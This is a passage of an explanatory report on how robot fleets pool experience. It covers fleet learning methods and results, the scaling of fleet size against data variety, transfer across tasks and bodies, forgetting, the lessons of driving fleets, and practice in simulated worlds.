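H is the number of movements in a chunk, here 30, and τ sets how optimistic the target is. Suppose the robot has lifted a teapot, and the recordings contain five ways to continue, scored 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The average of 0.38 obscures the one continuation that works well. With τ at 0.9, the target uses the highest score, so lifting the teapot gets credit for a success that some robot has shown is possible.

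One good score might be a fluke, so the method lowers τ when the scores are widely spread. During practice on the fleet, τ is 0.9 minus 0.3 times a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. At maximum uncertainty, τ is 0.6, and the target in the teapot example falls to 0.3.

The next step is policy improvement, which uses the critic to change what the robots do. The aim is a policy in which

new probability of a movement ∝ original probability × exp(Q / λ)

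The original probability comes from a policy trained on demonstrations, and λ limits how far the new policy can depart from that one. Wang and colleagues set λ to 2, so a score of 1 raises a movement's probability by a factor of only about 1.6 relative to a movement with a score of 0. A robot may make a couple of hundred such choices in one long job, so small changes add up. Because the policy builds each movement gradually from random numbers, the method also splits the critic's guidance into small corrections, one for each stage.

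The policy first trained on 652 hours of stored recordings. About a third of them showed failures, including many hours of people deliberately exploring ways a task could go wrong. The 16 robots then practised for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience.

| Training | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 76% | 68% |
| Demonstrations, plus corrections and successes from the fleet | 85% | 73% |
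| Value learning on stored recordings | 88% | 79% |
| Value learning, then practice on the fleet | 95% | 91% |

The average success of 95% combines two kinds of score. For restocking, the score is the share of trials in which the robot succeeded. For the long tasks, evaluators marked each step and gave half a mark if it needed a second try, so a score of 91% does not mean that the robots finished 91% of the jobs. A robot that got each step right 91% of the time would complete a six-step job without a mistake in only 57% of its attempts.

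Wang and colleagues also trained with a more conventional critic that learns a single number for each situation. With that critic, practice on the fleet raised the score on long tasks from 72% to 78%, half the improvement from their own method. The value of a fleet's experience evidently depends a lot on the learning method. They tested only one fleet size, so their results don't show how much worse four robots would have done than 16.

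### Using failures to find the right examples

People had to watch the robots in both of these systems and take over when necessary, which becomes harder as a fleet grows. In October 2026, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues from AgiBot, Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI published *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which describes a method that uses no human corrections in its last stage. They call it Collective Experience Learning and tested it on as many as 96 robots.

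The robots learned five jobs: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a charger and putting a phone in its place, screwing a stool together, and packing a phone with its accessories. Training for each job had three stages. A policy first learned from human demonstrations, then from corrections people made while the robots practised. In the last stage, the robots worked without corrections, and people only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

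The last stage uses failures to decide which successes deserve more attention. Suppose a robot is closing the phone box and the lid topples over:

1. The software takes up to three seconds of the failed attempt, ending a third of a second before it stopped. This should cover the moments when things went wrong.
2. It converts each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
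3. It compares this sequence with the successful attempts in a shared store, most of which come from other robots. In each one it finds the stretch that matches best, even if that robot was moving at a different speed.
4. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second before and after each. These should show robots getting the lid on from a similar position.
5. It raises the priority of those stretches, so that training uses them more often. The policy imitates the movements in them and never imitates the failed attempt.

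The rule for the priority of a chunk of movements is

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + (share of the chunk inside a matched stretch)

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If it lies entirely inside a matched stretch, this becomes 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, while a chunk with no match falls to 0.44. Training then uses the matched chunk more than three times as often. If many robots drop the lid, closing the box rises in priority. Once they stop dropping it, the extra priority fades.

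Yu and colleagues tested every policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data. The mean success rate over the five tasks was 36.3% after the demonstrations, 81.0% after the human corrections and 97.3% after the last stage with the largest fleets.

| Training | Flowers | T-shirt | Charger | Stool | Phone packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 35.8% | 65.0% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 1.7% |
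| Human corrections | 98.3% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| Last stage, 2 robots | – | – | 40.0% | – | – |
| Last stage, 4 robots | 96.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% | – | 50.8% |
| Last stage, 8 robots | 99.2% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| Last stage, 16 robots | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 86.7% |
| Last stage, 32 robots | – | – | – | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Last stage, 64 robots | – | – | – | – | 95.0% |
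| Last stage, 96 robots | – | – | – | – | 98.3% |

The stage with human corrections produced the largest gain, almost 45 points. The last stage added 16 points, but it removed six out of every seven remaining failures. Whether a robot can be left to work alone depends on those failures.

The results also bear on Silver and Sutton's claim that a system needs its own experience to do better than people. Six people who drove the robots remotely succeeded in 80.7% of their attempts, about the same as the 81.0% that the policies reached after human corrections. In the last stage, the policies did much better than that by imitating their own best attempts. Packing a phone by remote control is awkward, so this doesn't show that the robots do it better than people using their own hands.

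Choosing the examples seems to have been essential. When Yu and colleagues turned off the matching on phone packing with 16 robots, so that training used all the successes equally, the policy's success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. With matching, it rose to 86.7%. They prove that, under simplified conditions, a small update based on equally weighted successes should help a little, but they don't explain why a whole day of such updates did harm on the real robots.

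They also report better results than two other learning methods, which averaged about 85%. That comparison favours their method, because the others had much less data. On phone packing, one of them learned from 458 new attempts and the corrections from the earlier stage, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a day.

The method has been shown to work only within narrow limits. Each job had its own policy, whereas in Wang and colleagues' system one policy did all eight jobs. Every robot was the same model, so the tests show that a skill carries over to another copy of the machine, a much weaker result than transfer to a new task or body.

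### What each extra robot adds

Small fleets often made the policy worse. With eight robots, the last stage lowered the success rate on the stool from 81.7% to 75.0% and on phone packing from 79.2% to 70.8%. The smallest fleet tested on each of the five tasks lowered the policy's success rate, although on the flower task by only two trials in 120. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet doesn't produce enough varied successes to match the situations in which the policy fails.

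Larger fleets did better, but they also had more data. Robots in every fleet collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. The rise on phone packing from 86.7% to 98.3% could be due to the number of robots, the amount of data or both. Running 16 robots for six times as long, about 45 hours instead of the usual seven or eight, would help to separate the two.

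There is some evidence that variety matters apart from the amount of data. When people corrected only one robot during training, the resulting policy assembled the stool in 1.7% of trials on the test robots, down from 63.3% before the corrections. The policy may have learned the quirks of one machine and one operator. But a single robot also supplies little data, so this comparison, too, doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

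Pan and colleagues measured how long fleets of different sizes took to reach 80% on grocery restocking, so their results allow a rough check from the other direction.

| Robots | Time to reach 80% | Total robot time | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 174 minutes | 174 minutes | 80.5% |
| 2 | 127 minutes | 253 minutes | 88.7% |
| 4 | 72 minutes | 287 minutes | 92.5% |

In this test, four robots reached the same level only 2.4 times as fast as one, although Pan and colleagues call the speed-up near-linear. The four used 65% more robot time in total, so each hour of practice contributed less to learning than it did with a single robot. Part of the reason may be that the central learner had less time to train on the data they sent.

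A shortage of people can also limit a fleet's learning. In the human-correction stage of Yu and colleagues' experiment, the stool policy reached 80% with four robots, stayed there with eight and fell to 63.3% with 16. They think this may be because too few people were available to watch and correct the robots. In the last stage, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, which takes less skill than driving a robot out of trouble. That is the stage's main attraction for anyone planning a fleet of thousands. People still had to mark and reset about 24 attempts a minute during the 96-robot run.

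### Faults, old versions and bad updates

In a fleet of 96 robots, something is nearly always broken. In just under seven working hours, Yu and colleagues recorded 30 faults on 22 of the robots, including computers running out of memory, dropped network connections, and faulty batteries and joints. If faults that struck several robots together are counted as one event, a new one occurred every 22 minutes on average.

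Restarting the whole system after each fault would waste a lot of robot time. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records and calculated that, if each restart had taken ten minutes, the fleet would have completed only 74% as many attempts. Their software restarts only the program for the robot that failed, and faults took up 1.3% of the fleet's time. If each update had had to wait for a finished attempt from every robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as much data.

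Even so, on average only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment, not counting the lunch break. Faults accounted for about one of the 31 idle robots. Most of the others were waiting between attempts while people put the phones, boxes and chargers back in place.

A fleet that never waits always has some robots running an old version of the policy. In Wang and colleagues' system, a finished recording typically took 41 seconds to become available to the learner, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot, which might still be minutes from finishing its current attempt. The learner therefore trains partly on mistakes that a newer version no longer makes. Updating too often can also hurt performance. On phone packing with 16 robots, Yu and colleagues got 75.0% when they updated the robots every 100 training steps, 86.7% with every 500 and 80.0% with every 1,500. They suggest that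 with very frequent updates, the robots gather too little experience with each version.

Old messages can do more harm than old policies. In the 96-robot system, a robot sends its camera images to distant computers, which send back the next movements. If the robot's program crashes and restarts before the reply arrives, the robot could receive movements meant for its position before the crash. It might carry them out, and the recording would then pair them with the wrong images without any error message. Yu and colleagues prevent this by labelling each message with the identity of the program that requested it, so a restarted program can discard replies meant for the one that crashed.

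A recording of one phone-packing attempt takes up 1.58 gigabytes, so 24 attempts a minute produce about 5 gigabits a second. The robots were all on one site with a dedicated 30-gigabit connection to the computing centre. A robot doing the same work in a home would have to upload about 50 megabits every second, more than many household connections can manage, unless it compressed its recordings or sent only some of them. Sending weights instead could also require large uploads, since a full set for π0.5 takes up 7.24 gigabytes, as much as four or five of these recordings. Duan and colleagues cut that to 0.24 gigabytes by training only a small set of added weights. This did not reduce π0.5's performance, but SmolVLA's success rate fell by 20 points.

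Robots that share one policy also share its mistakes. A worn joint affects one robot, but a bad update affects every robot that loads it, and the damage can be severe, as when the stool policy fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. Wrong labels can also spread errors. If a tired operator marks a half-closed box as a success, training can copy the movements that left it half closed into the whole fleet's policy. In the published algorithms for both SOP and Learning While Deploying, new weights go straight from the learner to all the robots without being tested first. That is reasonable in a laboratory with people standing by, but not in a house with children. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly deal with safety.

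As a precaution, each new version can be tried on a few robots first. A dramatic failure would show up within minutes, but a small decline is hard to detect in a policy that nearly always succeeds. Reliably distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 95% one takes about 600 trials of each version by the usual statistical standards. A fleet that completes 24 attempts a minute could run these trials in under an hour, while a single robot would need more than three days.

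## Whether pooled robot experience adds up to general ability

The 96-robot fleet became very good at packing phones. Some people hope for much more from fleets: if enough robots share everything they learn, the shared model should eventually be able to do almost anything. That inference depends on three steps:

1. Practice at some tasks makes the model better at tasks that no robot has practised.
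2. Experience gained in one body helps the model control other bodies.
3. What the model learns from robots also improves its thinking when no robot is involved, for example when it plans a journey or works out why a machine has jammed.

If the last step alone failed, the result could still be an excellent household robot. That would be some progress towards general intelligence under definitions that include physical tasks, but little under cognitive definitions.

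### From one task to another

The fleet experiments provide little evidence about new tasks, because they measured improvement on jobs the robots were already practising. The Toyota study by Lin, Arora and colleagues provides better evidence, because its simulated tests included eight tasks that required skills missing from the training data, though with familiar objects in familiar surroundings. When the researchers added 1,150 hours of recordings from 12 other robot set-ups, covering 924 tasks, their own robot did better on the new tasks.

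The gain was largest when the policy learned from the other robots first and then only from the robot it would control, so pooled experience helped most as preparation for specialising.

It is often unclear how much of a robot's success at a new task comes from robot experience. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) instructed a robot arm to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character from Pokémon. Their best policy succeeded in 60% of trials, although it had learned nothing about cartoons from the robot recordings. It had learned to recognize the character from the text and pictures used to train the underlying vision-language model.

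*Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) relies even more on that kind of knowledge. Its model marks a path through a scene, and ordinary motion-planning software moves the arm along it. Without training on the tasks, it outperformed the best policy trained on them by 32.8%. So robots do apply earlier learning to new tasks, but part of that learning comes from people's writing and photographs.

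### From one body to another

In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions pooled more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. In laboratories with little data of their own, RT-1-X, a model trained on the pooled recordings, had an average success rate about 50% higher than the methods those laboratories had been using. In laboratories that already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than a model trained only on the laboratory's own recordings, and only a much larger model, RT-2-X, did better.

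One of the project's experiments is still among the clearest demonstrations of transfer between robot bodies. The researchers tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in recordings of a different arm but not in its own. The large model succeeded 27% of the time without the pooled data and 76% with it. When the researchers removed the other arm's recordings from the pool, success fell to 43%, so most of the improvement came from that arm's data.

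Newer models now perform far better than these. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 1.1% for RT-1-X and 57.1% for the more recent π0.5 in a simulated test of four simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

Twenty-two kinds of robot are too few to show how transfer changes as the number of bodies grows. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, used software to generate 1,012 simulated bodies: humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged ones, with different leg lengths, numbers of knees and ranges of joint movement. Their experiment worked like this:

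1. They set aside a fifth of the bodies for testing.
2. Each remaining body learned to walk by reinforcement learning, with its own expert policy. This took five days on 160 graphics processors.
3. The experts then demonstrated walking, and a single shared policy learned to imitate them all.
4. The researchers repeated step 3 with different numbers of bodies and tested each shared policy on the bodies it had never controlled.

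A policy normally has a fixed number of outputs, which is a problem when robots have different numbers of joints. Here the policy receives each joint's description and current position. It combines these into a summary of the whole body, then uses the summary and each joint's description to produce one command per joint. The same network can therefore control any of the bodies.

Training on more robot bodies led to better walking on unfamiliar ones. With all three kinds of robot together, the average reward rose from 18 to nearly 30 when the researchers used all the training bodies instead of 5% of them. Ai and colleagues also found that adding bodies helped more than adding data from a few fixed bodies. The improvement levelled off at around a hundred bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots, but humanoids, which fall over more easily, were still improving when all the training bodies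 were used.

The policy also worked on two real robots without further training. When the researchers restricted one knee of a four-legged robot, it walked with a stable limp. But every body in the study only had to move at a requested speed and direction, and legs of different lengths all do this by pushing against the ground. A robot with two fingers and one with five may need quite different methods to open a jar, so training on a hundred bodies might not be enough for a policy that controls hands.

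Companies report progress there too. Generalist says that GEN-1 now works with a broad range of robot hands, whereas Dream-1, from Dream Labs, still needs simple grippers. A new robot will probably soon start with many of the skills its predecessors learned, at least if its body is similar to theirs.

### From robots to reasoning

Nobody seems to have tested the last step directly. A good test would further train two copies of a strong general model, one on a large robot fleet's recordings and the other on the same amount of ordinary video. Researchers would then compare how well the two plan, explain and solve problems on tasks that don't involve robots. Most published experiments have measured how much general ability a model loses when it learns to control a robot.

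Training a model on robot recordings alone can appear to erase an earlier ability completely. Yu, Lian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, this way. Its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the decline.

A score of 0.04% is suspiciously low because the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that saw nothing would still get about half of them right by guessing. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is a different failure from no longer recognising a cup. *LangForce* (2026) mentions a similar explanation from earlier work on a model called ChatVLA, that robot training overwrites the links between what a model sees and the words for it, so some of the forgetting is "spurious".

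Hancock and colleagues came closer to a fair test. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on recordings of a small robot arm, training only a small set of added weights. They described each movement in ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, because the model could already process text. For comparison, they trained a second version on the same recordings, with the digits replaced by tokens that the model rarely uses. Both versions could still answer questions, so their scores give some idea of how robot data affects general ability.

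| Test | Before robot training | Movements as text | Movements as rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-level questions with pictures (MMMU) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| Questions that require looking at the picture (MMStar) | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Reading charts (ChartQA) | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 75.0 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

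On the twelve tests, the text version got worse on nine and better on three. The version with rare tokens got worse on all twelve. Both had learned from the same robot experience, so the three gains probably came from how the researchers wrote it down.

The last row counts most against the expectation that robot experience improves a model's understanding of the physical world. RealWorldQA tests models on the positions and sizes of things in ordinary photographs, where robot experience should be most likely to help, yet both versions lost at least six points. However, the experience came from a single kind of arm doing simple tasks, and a fleet of varied robots would provide much richer experience.

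Other training methods avoid most of the damage. *VLA-GSE* (2026) also found that adjusting all of a model's weights for robot control caused severe forgetting, while lighter methods kept its general scores close to the original. The model in *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* matched or slightly beat its original general scores. However, its training included general questions about pictures as well as spatial reasoning exercises, so any improvement may have nothing to do with robots.

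Larger models also seem to keep more of their language ability when trained on robot tasks. In 2023 Google trained a family of models, PaLM-E, on a mixture of robot tasks, pictures and text. The smallest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost only about 4%. The leading models of 2026 might therefore learn to control robots with hardly any loss. Robot training would then do no harm to reasoning, but the inference from pooled robot experience to general ability depends on robot training improving it.

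There is better evidence that general knowledge improves robot control than that robot experience improves general ability. Yu, Lian and colleagues built a policy from two copies of the same vision-language model. One copy stayed frozen to preserve its general knowledge, and the other learned to control the robot while drawing on the first. Average success on the four simple tasks rose from 55% to about 65%. A single model of twice the size reached only 56%, so the gain probably didn't come from the extra parameters.

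General-purpose models can also do surprisingly well with little or no extra robot training. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it produced a good likeness after five iterations. Astra may have been trained on some robot data, since OpenAI has a robotics team, but OpenAI released it as a general model with unusually good spatial reasoning and computer skills.

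A defender of the third step can reply that the robot datasets in these experiments are tiny. Language models showed little reasoning ability until they were large and had been trained on a great deal of text, and robot experience might likewise lead to general ability beyond some scale. This is possible, but so far no measured trend supports it.

### Why new learning damages old learning

Forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Suppose a network had only one weight, w, and its error on an old skill was (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Its error on a new skill is (w − 3)². Training on the new skill alone moves w to 3, which reduces the new error to zero and raises the old one from 0 to 4. Training does not correct this increase because the old skill is no longer in the data.

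If the training data contains both skills in equal amounts, w settles at 2 and each error is 1. This is why fleet systems keep mixing old recordings with new ones. A second weight could remove the conflict by letting each skill use its own, which may be part of why PaLM-E's larger versions forgot less. The limit that Generalist found in its billion-parameter robot models seems related. Researchers had previously seen it in language models about a hundredth of that size.

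People also have to fit new skills in among old ones, but they learn on several timescales at once. Fellous and colleagues write that getting used to a sensation takes seconds, adjusting a movement takes hours and lifelong learning takes years. They point out that language models have only two timescales, a long and expensive training run followed by use, when the weights don't change. People update their memories every day and consolidate them during sleep with little harm to older ones, whereas attempts to make language models learn continually have degraded what they learned in their original training.

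A fleet that retrains every night learns a little like a person who sleeps on the day's events, and in the systems described earlier, new weights reached the robots within minutes. The main difference is therefore now how much a single experience changes later behavior, rather than how quickly learning happens. A person who burns a hand on a pan can be careful with that pan from then on, while a single burnt gripper would be one recording among thousands and might barely change the shared weights.

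Sharing also makes it harder to learn what is particular to one place. Suppose one family keeps its bowls on the left and another keeps them on the right. If the policy can't tell the kitchens apart, it will learn from the pooled recordings that bowls are on the left about half the time, which is useless to both families. The shared model needs a separate memory for each home, such as a file of notes or a small set of local weights, and that memory has to last much longer than GEN-1.5's 30 seconds.

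A fleet could combine the two, with each robot keeping notes during the day and the central learner using the generally useful ones to update the shared weights at night. It would need some way to decide which lessons apply everywhere. If a robot notes that a particular drawer sticks, it should keep that note for its own house and share only the lesson that drawers sometimes stick.

### A thousand robots with one job

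What a fleet can learn depends on how many different situations it meets. Suppose every job contains 1,000 situations, such as a mug lying on its side behind a plate, and that each is equally likely to come up on any attempt. If N is the number of situations in a job and n is the number of attempts at it, a fleet should expect to have met this many:

N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ]

A fleet of 1,000 robots does a single job, and each robot makes 100 attempts a day. A second fleet has only ten robots, which work at the same speed but divide their attempts evenly among 100 different jobs. After ten days the totals are:

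| Fleet | Attempts | Attempts per job | Different situations met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots, one job | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 robots, 100 jobs | 10,000 | 100 | about 9,500 |

The small fleet has encountered over nine times as many situations in a hundredth as many attempts. The large fleet would typically have encountered every situation in its job on the first morning, after seven or eight attempts per robot, and its later attempts would repeat those situations.

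A large fleet is useful because it is more likely to encounter rare situations. If a fault occurs once in a million attempts, the large fleet has a 63% chance of encountering it within the ten days, while the small fleet has a chance of about one in ten thousand on any given job. One encounter is also seldom enough to learn from. A thousand robots on one job will make the policy more reliable at that job, as the phone-packing results showed, but training on a variety of jobs does more to help it handle jobs it hasn't seen.

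The largest commercial robot fleets collect a lot of data, but without much variety. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in over 300 warehouses and sorting centres, and expects a shared model to make their travel 10% more efficient. That model belongs to a family called DeepFleet, which Amazon trained on millions of hours of warehouse data to predict robot traffic. Learning to predict traffic is useful, but it would not help a robot with a task such as folding a towel.

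Ambi Robotics trained a model called PRIME-1 on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of package sorting, the equivalent of one robot working around the clock for 17 years. The company reports improvements in depth perception, picking and quality control, all within package sorting.

Xiaomi (2026) used less data than that, about 100,000 hours, but gathered it in more than 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces. The model's prediction error fell steadily as the model and its data grew. People made most of the recordings with hand-held devices, without a robot, and the company later added 7,200 hours of robot data from real homes. People can still go to more places and do more things than any robot fleet, so for now they are the better source of varied data.

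### What driving fleets have learned

Cars have pooled their experience for longer and on a larger scale than any other robots. By September 2025, the cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 127 million miles with no one at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with its driver-assistance system by the end of 2025, but a person was still responsible for taking over.

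At an average of 30 miles an hour, 7 billion miles would take over 230 million hours, more than 400 times the data behind GEN-1. Far less than that reaches the training computers, because Tesla's cars upload only selected clips. Tesla had dozens of times Waymo's mileage at the end of 2025, but Waymo had far more experience of driving with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, and use detailed maps. Sensors and engineering evidently mattered as well as mileage.

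Learning to drive safely takes a lot of data because the worst events are rare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles just to measure whether its cars have a lower death rate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, estimated in January 2026 that this single skill, driving safely without supervision, would take about 10 billion miles of training data.

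In 2024 Waymo's researchers trained an experimental model called EMMA to plan a route through traffic, detect objects and map the road. It did better at each task when it learned all three together. But EMMA started from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so once again a machine that moves drew on knowledge from general training. There is no comparable evidence that learning to drive has made a model better at anything else.

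This is only moderate evidence against the hope that pooled experience will lead to general intelligence, because nobody designed the driving fleets for that purpose. Their networks have to run on a computer in the car, and the companies train them to drive well. But it does show that an enormous amount of real-world experience does not produce general ability by itself.

Large fleets can also be slow to learn things that people find easy. A learner driver needs only one sentence in a handbook to learn not to pass a stopped school bus. But in late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty times when Waymo cars had illegally passed one, some of them after the company had sent out a fix.

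Pooling experience is both harder and more promising for household robots than for cars. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, and its basic controls are steering, speeding up and slowing down. A household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on and has many joints to control. But a kitchen offers far more kinds of task than a road does, so each hour there could teach a shared model more that is useful elsewhere.

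The harder problem is getting enough robots into kitchens. Dream Labs points out that cars were useful before they could drive themselves, so millions of people bought them and supplied driving data just by using them. Hardly anyone will buy a robot that can't yet do anything. A pair of capable arms can now cost as little as $2,000, and falling prices should help, as should models that work reasonably well on a new robot from the start. But the first robots to sell will probably be those that reliably do one or two chores, such as folding laundry, and they will mostly collect data on those chores.

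## Experience gained in simulated worlds

A robot's control software can practise in a simulated kitchen before anyone buys the robot. The simulation can come from a physics engine, which calculates what happens next from equations that people wrote, or from a world model, a neural network that has learned, mostly from video, to predict what happens next.

### Practice inside a physics engine

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, used NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator to teach football to the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Practice works like this:

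1. The policy receives 106 numbers. They include the position and speed of each of the robot's 29 joints, how the body is tilting and turning, where the ball is, and a command, such as to kick the ball at a certain speed in a certain direction.
2. The policy chooses a target position for every joint.
3. The engine calculates the forces from motors, gravity and contact, moves everything forward by a fraction of a second, and returns the new positions and speeds.
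4. A formula turns the result into a reward, for example for how closely the ball's speed matches the command.
5. After many such steps, training makes the movements that turned out better than expected more likely.

The last step uses a standard method called proximal policy optimisation. For each movement, it tries to maximise

min(r × A, r′ × A)

Here A is how much better the movement turned out than expected, r is its new probability divided by its old one, and r′ is r kept within narrow limits, usually 0.8 to 1.2. If a kick went well, making it up to 20% more likely raises the formula's value, but any further increase adds nothing, so one lucky kick can't change the policy much.

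Simulated practice is fast. According to Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026), the robot maker Boston Dynamics simulated a year of practice at a trick kick in 24 hours. A simulator can also start an attempt from any saved moment. Shao and colleagues started some attempts at one skill from the position where another had ended. This raised the success rate of kicks straight after a dribble from 78% to 87.5%, but made the robot worse at stopping passes.

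### The difference between simulation and reality

An engine's numbers are never exactly right, and a policy can come to depend on them. A robot that has only walked on one simulated floor may slip on a real one that is slightly smoother. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated copy of the world different properties. The policy then has to maximise its average reward over all of them:

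average over ξ of R(policy, ξ)

Here ξ is one set of properties and R is the reward the policy earns with them. Shao and colleagues varied friction, bounciness, the ball's mass, the robot's centre of mass and the delay before its motors respond. They also pushed the robot at random and put errors of up to 2 centimetres into the ball's reported position. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world is one more variation. But with very wide ranges, a policy that must handle both ice and carpet may move too cautiously on either.

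Another approach is to make the simulator more accurate. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes ASAP, a method that uses recordings of a real robot's movements to correct the simulated ones before further practice.

Shao and colleagues tested their policy on a real G1, with 20 trials of each skill and no further training.

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
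|---|---|---|
| Moving: error in speed | 19% | 22% |
| Moving: error in direction | 6° | 14° |
| Dribbling: error in ball speed | 9% | 30% |
| Stopping a pass: how far the ball travels after contact | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |
| Kicking: error in direction | 4° | 10° |
| Kicking: error in ball speed | 8% | 47% |

The robot kept to the right walking speed almost as well as in simulation, but it kicked the ball much too hard. Shao and colleagues measured how the real ball bounced and rolled, and both measurements fell within the ranges they had used in simulation. They suspect that the kicks were too hard because the simulated ball is rigid, whereas a real one squashes against the foot. Varying the mass or bounciness of a rigid ball does not reproduce this squashing.

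The reported success rate for kicks was only about three percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation. But a real kick counted as a success if it went in the right direction, while a simulated one also needed the right speed.

Walking transfers well from simulation to real robots because physics engines represent its mechanics accurately. A robot has stiff parts of known size and weight, its feet touch hard ground only briefly, and each step can correct errors in the last. The robot can also sense its own joints and tilt without a camera. This is why Ai and colleagues' walking policy worked on two real robots without further training.

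Soft and sticky objects are much harder to simulate. A towel can fold in so many ways that an engine has to divide it into thousands of small pieces and calculate how each one pulls on its neighbours. How well a strip of tape sticks depends on dust, temperature and how often it has been peeled off. Small errors also build up for as long as the hand holds the object, and some mistakes, such as tearing the tape, can't be undone. Domain randomisation works when the engine has the right equation but a number in it is uncertain, whereas for tape or dough the equation itself is often crude or missing.

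### Skild's 140 years of football

In September 2026, the American company Skild AI announced that its S1 robot model had learned football through more than 140 years of simulated play against itself. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) lists human videos, recordings from gloves, teleoperation and simulation among the model's earlier training. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that S1 then practised drills, such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds. Each drill had its own reward and a human example to follow.

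Self-play began only after these drills. The policy's only objective was to score goals, and it played against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. According to Skild, the policy could barely walk in its first few simulated months and could not get up after a fall until it was "college-aged". It later learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle, without a separate reward for any of these skills.

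The choice of opponents affects training. *KlaskTron* (2026), which describes a robot platform for a table game, compares several ways of choosing them. Playing only against the best past version of the policy made training unstable because the policy met too little variety. Choosing from all past versions worked, whether at random or with a preference for recent ones. With that preference, each version was 0.9 times as likely to be chosen as the next newer one, so the policy still often met much older versions.

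Skild has not published how long the 140 years took to run. They would have taken 140 days at the speed of Boston Dynamics' training. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* claims that its simulation tools give Skild "a millennium of experience within days". At that rate, the 140 years would have taken about a day.

The evidence from real robots is thin. Skild put the policy into a Unitree G1 and released video of it playing against a person, and says it can also play against other robots. It gave no scores, success rates or counts of falls. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, also mentions passing in early games with four players. The video shows that the skills can transfer to a real robot, but not how often they do or how much worse they get. Shao and colleagues' measurements on the same model of robot suggest that ball control probably degrades more than running.

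Robots had learned football this way before. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a miniature humanoid from Google DeepMind that learned to recover from falls, anticipate the ball and block shots in one-on-one games. Skild's more interesting claim is that self-play can make a general robot model more skilled than the people it learned from. To test this, the company would need to compare S1 with good human players, and with a model that had the same football practice but none of S1's earlier training.

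Human examples may still be hard to do without. Shao and colleagues gave their policy a store of natural movements learned from 2.5 hours of human football recordings, and it dribbled successfully in 90% of simulated attempts. A version trained with the same rewards but without the recordings failed in all 2,500 attempts, although it kicked and stopped the ball well.

### Worlds learned from video

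To simulate a kitchen in a physics engine, somebody has to build every object in it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, instead generates a world from a written description. An agent sees a picture and chooses an action, such as moving forward, and the model generates the next picture from that action and the earlier pictures.

Google tested this with SIMA, an agent that pursues goals in virtual worlds. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* explains that Genie 3 simulates the results of the agent's actions without any information about its goal. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a separate judge to decide from the images whether the agent has succeeded, and training uses that decision to update the agent's policy. Success is easier to judge in a physics engine, which stores the exact position of every object.

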